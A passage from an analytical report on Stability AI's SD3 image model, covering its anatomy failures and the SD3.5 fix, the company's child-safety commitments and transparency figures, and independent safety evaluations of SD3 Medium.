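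The amount of filtering may also have been very different. The researchers removed 1.2% of the pictures in the main comparison. Stability AI has not disclosed its share for SD3, but a filter as strict as the one for Stable Diffusion 2.0 could have removed many more pictures of ordinary people. The experiment's stricter filter, which removed another 14.7%, is a closer analogy, but the published quality comparison does not include the model trained on those more strictly filtered pictures. The training pictures also came from other image generators, so most had probably already passed through another company's filters.

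The researchers also did not test SD3 itself. The first version of their paper, dated 27 May 2026, has a chart of unsafe output from released models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL but not SD3.

A proper test would compare two copies of SD3 Medium, one trained with the filter for explicit images and one without, by counting limbs in a few thousand pictures of people sleeping, swimming and doing gymnastics. Without that test, the most plausible explanation is that the model had seen too few unusual poses and was too small, or too poorly trained, to make up for it. The filter probably contributed to the shortage, given what happened with version 2.0, but how much is unknown. Users who treated it as the proven cause overstated the evidence.

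### The repair

The licence caused a separate dispute. On 17 June Civitai temporarily banned SD3 models and any models trained on pictures generated by SD3, because Maier feared that a future owner of Stability AI might use the licence to demand fees or removals. In July Stability AI introduced the more generous Community License in response and promised not to make people who followed its terms delete their pictures or fine-tuned models.

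In the same July post, the company said it aimed to release "a much improved version in the coming weeks". The release took more than fifteen weeks, and SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases next-gen open-source Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024) reported the launch on 22 October. In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, Stability AI admitted that SD3 Medium "didn't fully meet our standards" and said it had chosen further development over a quick fix. It published the weights of an 8.1-billion-parameter Large model and a faster Turbo version that day, and those of a new 2.5-billion-parameter Medium model on 29 October.

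Stability AI illustrated the Stable Diffusion 3.5 announcement with a woman lying on grass, a joke PetaPixel appreciated in *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass*. One picture chosen by the developer is weak evidence of how often the new models get a body right. The fix also doesn't show what caused the original fault, since the company changed Medium's architecture and training methods together, and Basse mentioned better dataset curation and captions for the new family as well. The company did not say whether it had loosened the filter for explicit images.

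The safety section of the October announcement was shorter than the one in June. Stability AI repeated that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent misuse, but left out both the "numerous safeguards" and the claim of extensive internal and external testing.

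## The promised collaboration with outside experts and the evidence it left

In its 2024 posts about SD3, Stability AI did not name any of the researchers and experts it said it was working with. It has since named one outside tester, a British police unit that checked whether SD3 could produce CSAM, and has listed several child-protection groups as partners. It has never said who ran the external tests for gore and adult sexual content that the June 2024 model card mentions.

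### The child-safety commitments of April 2024

In April 2024, while SD3 was still in preview, Stability AI joined a set of child-safety commitments led by Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that promotes responsible technology. According to Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, the company would:

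- stress-test its models throughout development for their ability to produce CSAM, as far as the law allows, and use the findings in further training
- assess models before hosting them on its own platforms, working with law enforcement agencies where possible
- release models in phases when the risks are unknown, and watch for abuse before a broad launch
- keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content in its training data
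- attach provenance information by default to every image its models produce
- add a child safety section to its model cards
- publish a progress report every year from 2025.

Outsiders can check several of these commitments, so they are firmer than the February pledges. The promise to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content also addresses Thiel's warning about models that combine the two.

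The commitment to assess models before "hosting" them covers the company's own platforms, where it can still block a harmful image. Published weights fall under a broader promise to release and distribute models only after evaluating them for child safety. Neither promise sets a minimum amount of testing or a result that would stop a release.

### The police test of SD3

The only public account of a named outsider testing SD3 before release is one sentence in Stability AI's transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025. The company wrote that it had worked with the Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Covert Intelligence Team (OCCIT), a UK law enforcement unit, on red-teaming exercises "on our Stable Diffusion 3 model prior to release". The company reported that the exercises produced no child sexual abuse material.

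If the account is accurate, Stability AI kept its April promise by taking the model, before release, to specialists who know how offenders work. That is much better than a reference to external testing that doesn't name the testers.

But the sentence leaves out almost everything a reader needs to judge the result. Stability AI planned SD3 in several sizes and did not say which one OCCIT tested. "Release" could mean the API launch in April or the publication of SD3 Medium's weights in June. If the testers used the hosted service with its filters on, their results would reflect the filters as well as the model. OCCIT does not appear to have published its own account of the testing.

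The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of producing an illegal picture, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 50 clean attempts, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 6%. After 5,000 clean attempts, the limit falls to about 0.06%. Both limits assume that the testers' prompts resemble those of offenders.

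The method may matter more. Stability AI acknowledged in the April commitments that offenders "have built models specifically to produce" this material. They can do so by fine-tuning an open model. If OCCIT typed prompts into an unmodified SD3, its result is reassuring about casual misuse but is little evidence of what a determined offender could do with the weights and a collection of pictures.

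The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) advises readers of such results to ask what a company tested, how, and what it changed afterwards, and to treat missing context as a limit on what the results can support. The Tech Coalition is an industry alliance against online child abuse that Stability AI has since joined. The paper also warns that manual testing, though good at finding new kinds of attack, generally does not give statistically representative results. By this standard, the OCCIT sentence establishes little beyond the fact that a test took place.

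### Why testers ask for pictures of adults

In its own tests, Stability AI used prompts for adult nudity and adult sexual activity. The Tech Coalition explains that the law limits what a company may generate or possess, even for a safety test, so testers look for lawful substitutes.

Adult nudity is a sensible thing to test for because models combine ideas. A model that cannot draw a naked adult probably lacks one of the two things it would need to produce a sexual picture of a child. Failing the test is less informative, because a model that draws naked adults may or may not be able to produce CSAM, and the tester cannot lawfully find out by trying.

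Stability AI reported that it had tested 100% of its models in this way and found "CSAM and CSEM related issues" in 0% of them (CSEM is child sexual exploitation material). It did not say how much adult nudity a model could produce before the company counted it as an issue. The company also said that it gives any model with a harmful capability further safety training before release, using techniques such as safety LoRAs. The 0% figure may mean that the CSAM tests never led to this training, or it may describe the models after they were corrected.

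### The other figures in the transparency report

Stability AI also searched "a subset of our current training data" for CSAM using hash lists, which are catalogues of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and found no matches. The lists came from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds and removes such images.

This method finds only images already catalogued, and the company did not give the size of the subset. At the rate of suspected images that Thiel found in LAION-5B, a random sample of a million pictures from that index would more likely than not have contained none. The "current" training data also may not be the data used for SD3. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Stability AI joins IWF’s mission to make internet a safer space* (2024) announced the company's access to the foundation's list on 8 July, almost four weeks after SD3 Medium came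 out.

Stability AI's count of zero can mean that the data was clean or that the search was not thorough. Portnoff and Simpson (2025) write in *Safety by Design*, Thorn's progress report on the April commitments, that Google found CSAM while preparing training data in 2025 and reported it to the authorities. Google's disclosure is arguably better evidence of a working search than Stability AI's zero.

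The company's 13 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children may involve fewer than 13 people, because it can file several reports about one user who tries to upload several images. The company received no reports from users about CSAM made with its models. Neither number covers what people made with downloaded copies of the models.

Among its April commitments, Stability AI promised to include provenance metadata by default in any image its models produced. The open models lacked this metadata, which broke the commitment. The company deserves some credit for admitting this plainly.

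Thorn let companies either answer a survey or point to a report of their own, and Portnoff and Simpson list Stability AI among those that pointed to a report. Companies that answered the survey could also ask Thorn to compare what they had done with what they had promised. Thorn wrote that it "has not independently confirmed, investigated or audited" the surveys or the companies' reports, so the OCCIT result still rests on Stability AI's own account.

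### Less detail in the next model cards

Stability AI described its testing in less detail when it released Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its SD3 Medium card referred to "internal and external red-teaming testing for specific, severe harms" and named them, starting with child sexual abuse. The cards for *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium* and *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* refer only to "red-teaming testing for certain harms", without mentioning external testers or naming any harm.

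The company also cut the warning that the model might "generate toxic or biased content". It kept the advice that developers should run their own tests and the statement that it had tested mainly in English. The newer cards give no test results either.

The April commitments included adding a child safety section to model cards. The SD3 Medium card has no such section, though it names child sexual abuse as something the testers looked for. The 3.5 cards, released six months after the commitments, do not mention children, so they give developers less information about child safety than the SD3 Medium card does. This doesn't prove that the company tested less, since it later reported stress-testing all its models.

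*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the 2023 White House commitments, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Stability AI scored 11 out of 30, or 36.7%. The average was 53.3%, and OpenAI had the highest score at 83.3%.

Stability AI earned points for external red-teaming, protecting children, and reporting its models' capabilities and limitations. It earned none for internal red-teaming, reporting its safety evaluations, or reporting its adversarial tests. The last two matter most here because the White House text specifically asked for them to be public.

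The score is a rough measure. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they didn't find enough public evidence, so a company could have done the work and still lost the point. Two scorers working independently agreed on only 75.6% of the answers before discussion. Three of the questions concern keeping unreleased weights secure, which matters less for a company that publishes its main models. Excluding them raises Stability AI's score only to 41%.

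### What independent tests of SD3 Medium found

Two studies measured harmful output from SD3 Medium after its release, and they disagree about how it compares with older models.

In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) tested the five most downloaded Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face and the five most downloaded on Civitai as of 16 June 2024, four days after SD3 Medium came out. Thirty of their prompts asked for nudity or sex and ten for violence. They ran each prompt 20 times on every model and had Hive, a commercial moderation service, classify the pictures. Ten more prompts placed celebrities in compromising scenes, but most of those pictures were too unrealistic to do much harm.

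SD3 Medium was the safest of the ten models. Hive passed 55.13% of its pictures, which matches 441 out of 800, compared with an average of 35.5% across the models and 18.38% for the worst. Hive flagged the other 45% or so, and the researchers saw no model refuse a prompt.

The ranking is encouraging for Stability AI's filtering, with some reservations. Hive's categories included merely suggestive pictures, so not everything it flagged was explicit. A picture could also pass because the model failed to produce what the prompt asked for, and SD3 Medium was notoriously bad at drawing bodies. The researchers steered every prompt towards adults, so the study did not test for CSAM.

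Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of prompts in *T2ISafety*. Their 1,787 toxicity prompts covered sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing images. Another 646 prompts tested privacy, which they defined to include pictures of public figures, identity documents and copyrighted material. They trained a classifier, ImageGuard, to evaluate the resulting pictures, and the table shows the share it classified as safe.

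| Model | Safe on toxicity prompts | Safe on privacy prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 52.7% | 55.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 59.1% | 45.2% |
| SDXL | 82.6% | 67.2% |
| SDXL Turbo | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| SD3 Medium | 60.0% | 34.0% |

In the comparison of 15 models, SD3 Medium did little better on toxicity than Stable Diffusion 2.1 and far worse than SDXL. Its privacy score was the lowest, possibly because it was better at lettering and following prompts, which would help it produce a convincing identity card. It had the best score of the 15 on a separate test of how evenly a model depicts people of different races when the prompt doesn't specify a race.

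The choice of prompts probably explains much of the disagreement. Three-quarters of Schneider and Hagendorff's general prompts were sexual, and sexual content was the main target of Stability AI's known safety work. Li and colleagues gave much more weight to other harms. The studies also used different classifiers, and ImageGuard makes mistakes. It scored 0.779 on toxicity, where 1 is perfect. Neither study compared SD3 Medium with an unfiltered copy, so neither can show how much the safeguards achieved.

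Even so, the first study makes the company's 0% figure harder to interpret. Schneider and Hagendorff found that all ten models strongly tended to produce sexual or nude pictures of adults when asked. If Stability AI treated adult nudity as a warning sign for CSAM, one would expect its tests to have flagged SD3 Medium. The company may have used a higher threshold, or its testers may have used prompts that the model handled better. Stability AI would need to publish its method to settle this.

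*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides newer evidence on open image models in general. The researchers tested five models with any external filters switched off. They had a language model rewrite ordinary news captions as harmful prompts, then asked people to rate 1,500 of the resulting pictures. Across the five models, 89.2% of the gore prompts and 47.6% of the sexual prompts produced harmful pictures.

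All five models readily produced violent images, and the ones users had fine-tuned were especially prone to producing sexual content. This fits the view that developers' safeguards work mainly against sexual images, and that users can remove those safeguards by fine-tuning.

### Partnerships and policies since the release

Stability AI named more partners after SD3 Medium came out. In the Internet Watch Foundation's July 2024 announcement, Ella Irwin, Stability AI's head of integrity, said the foundation had already connected the company with experts, which had "helped us develop safer products". She did not name the experts or the products. This help may have come in time for SD3, but Stability AI probably got access to the foundation's hash list too late.

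Stability AI then joined Pathways, the Tech Coalition's advice programme for firms building up their child-safety work. The company gave the date as July 2024 in its transparency report but as 2025 in a February 2026 announcement. In that announcement, made twenty months after SD3 Medium's release, it said it had become a full member of the coalition.

On its current safety page, Stability AI also names as partners the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and Australia's eSafety Commissioner, but does not say that any of these partners tested SD3. The company committed to publishing annual transparency reports from 2025, but as of December 2026 no report covering a period after April 2025 appears to be public.

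Stability AI's acceptable use policy has become stricter. The version that took effect on 31 July 2025 prohibits sexually explicit content, including content about sexual acts between adults. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the ban was new, and Civitai withdrew Stability AI's core models from its online image generator to comply. Civitai runs a public service and could lose its licence, unlike someone with a private copy of SD3 Medium.
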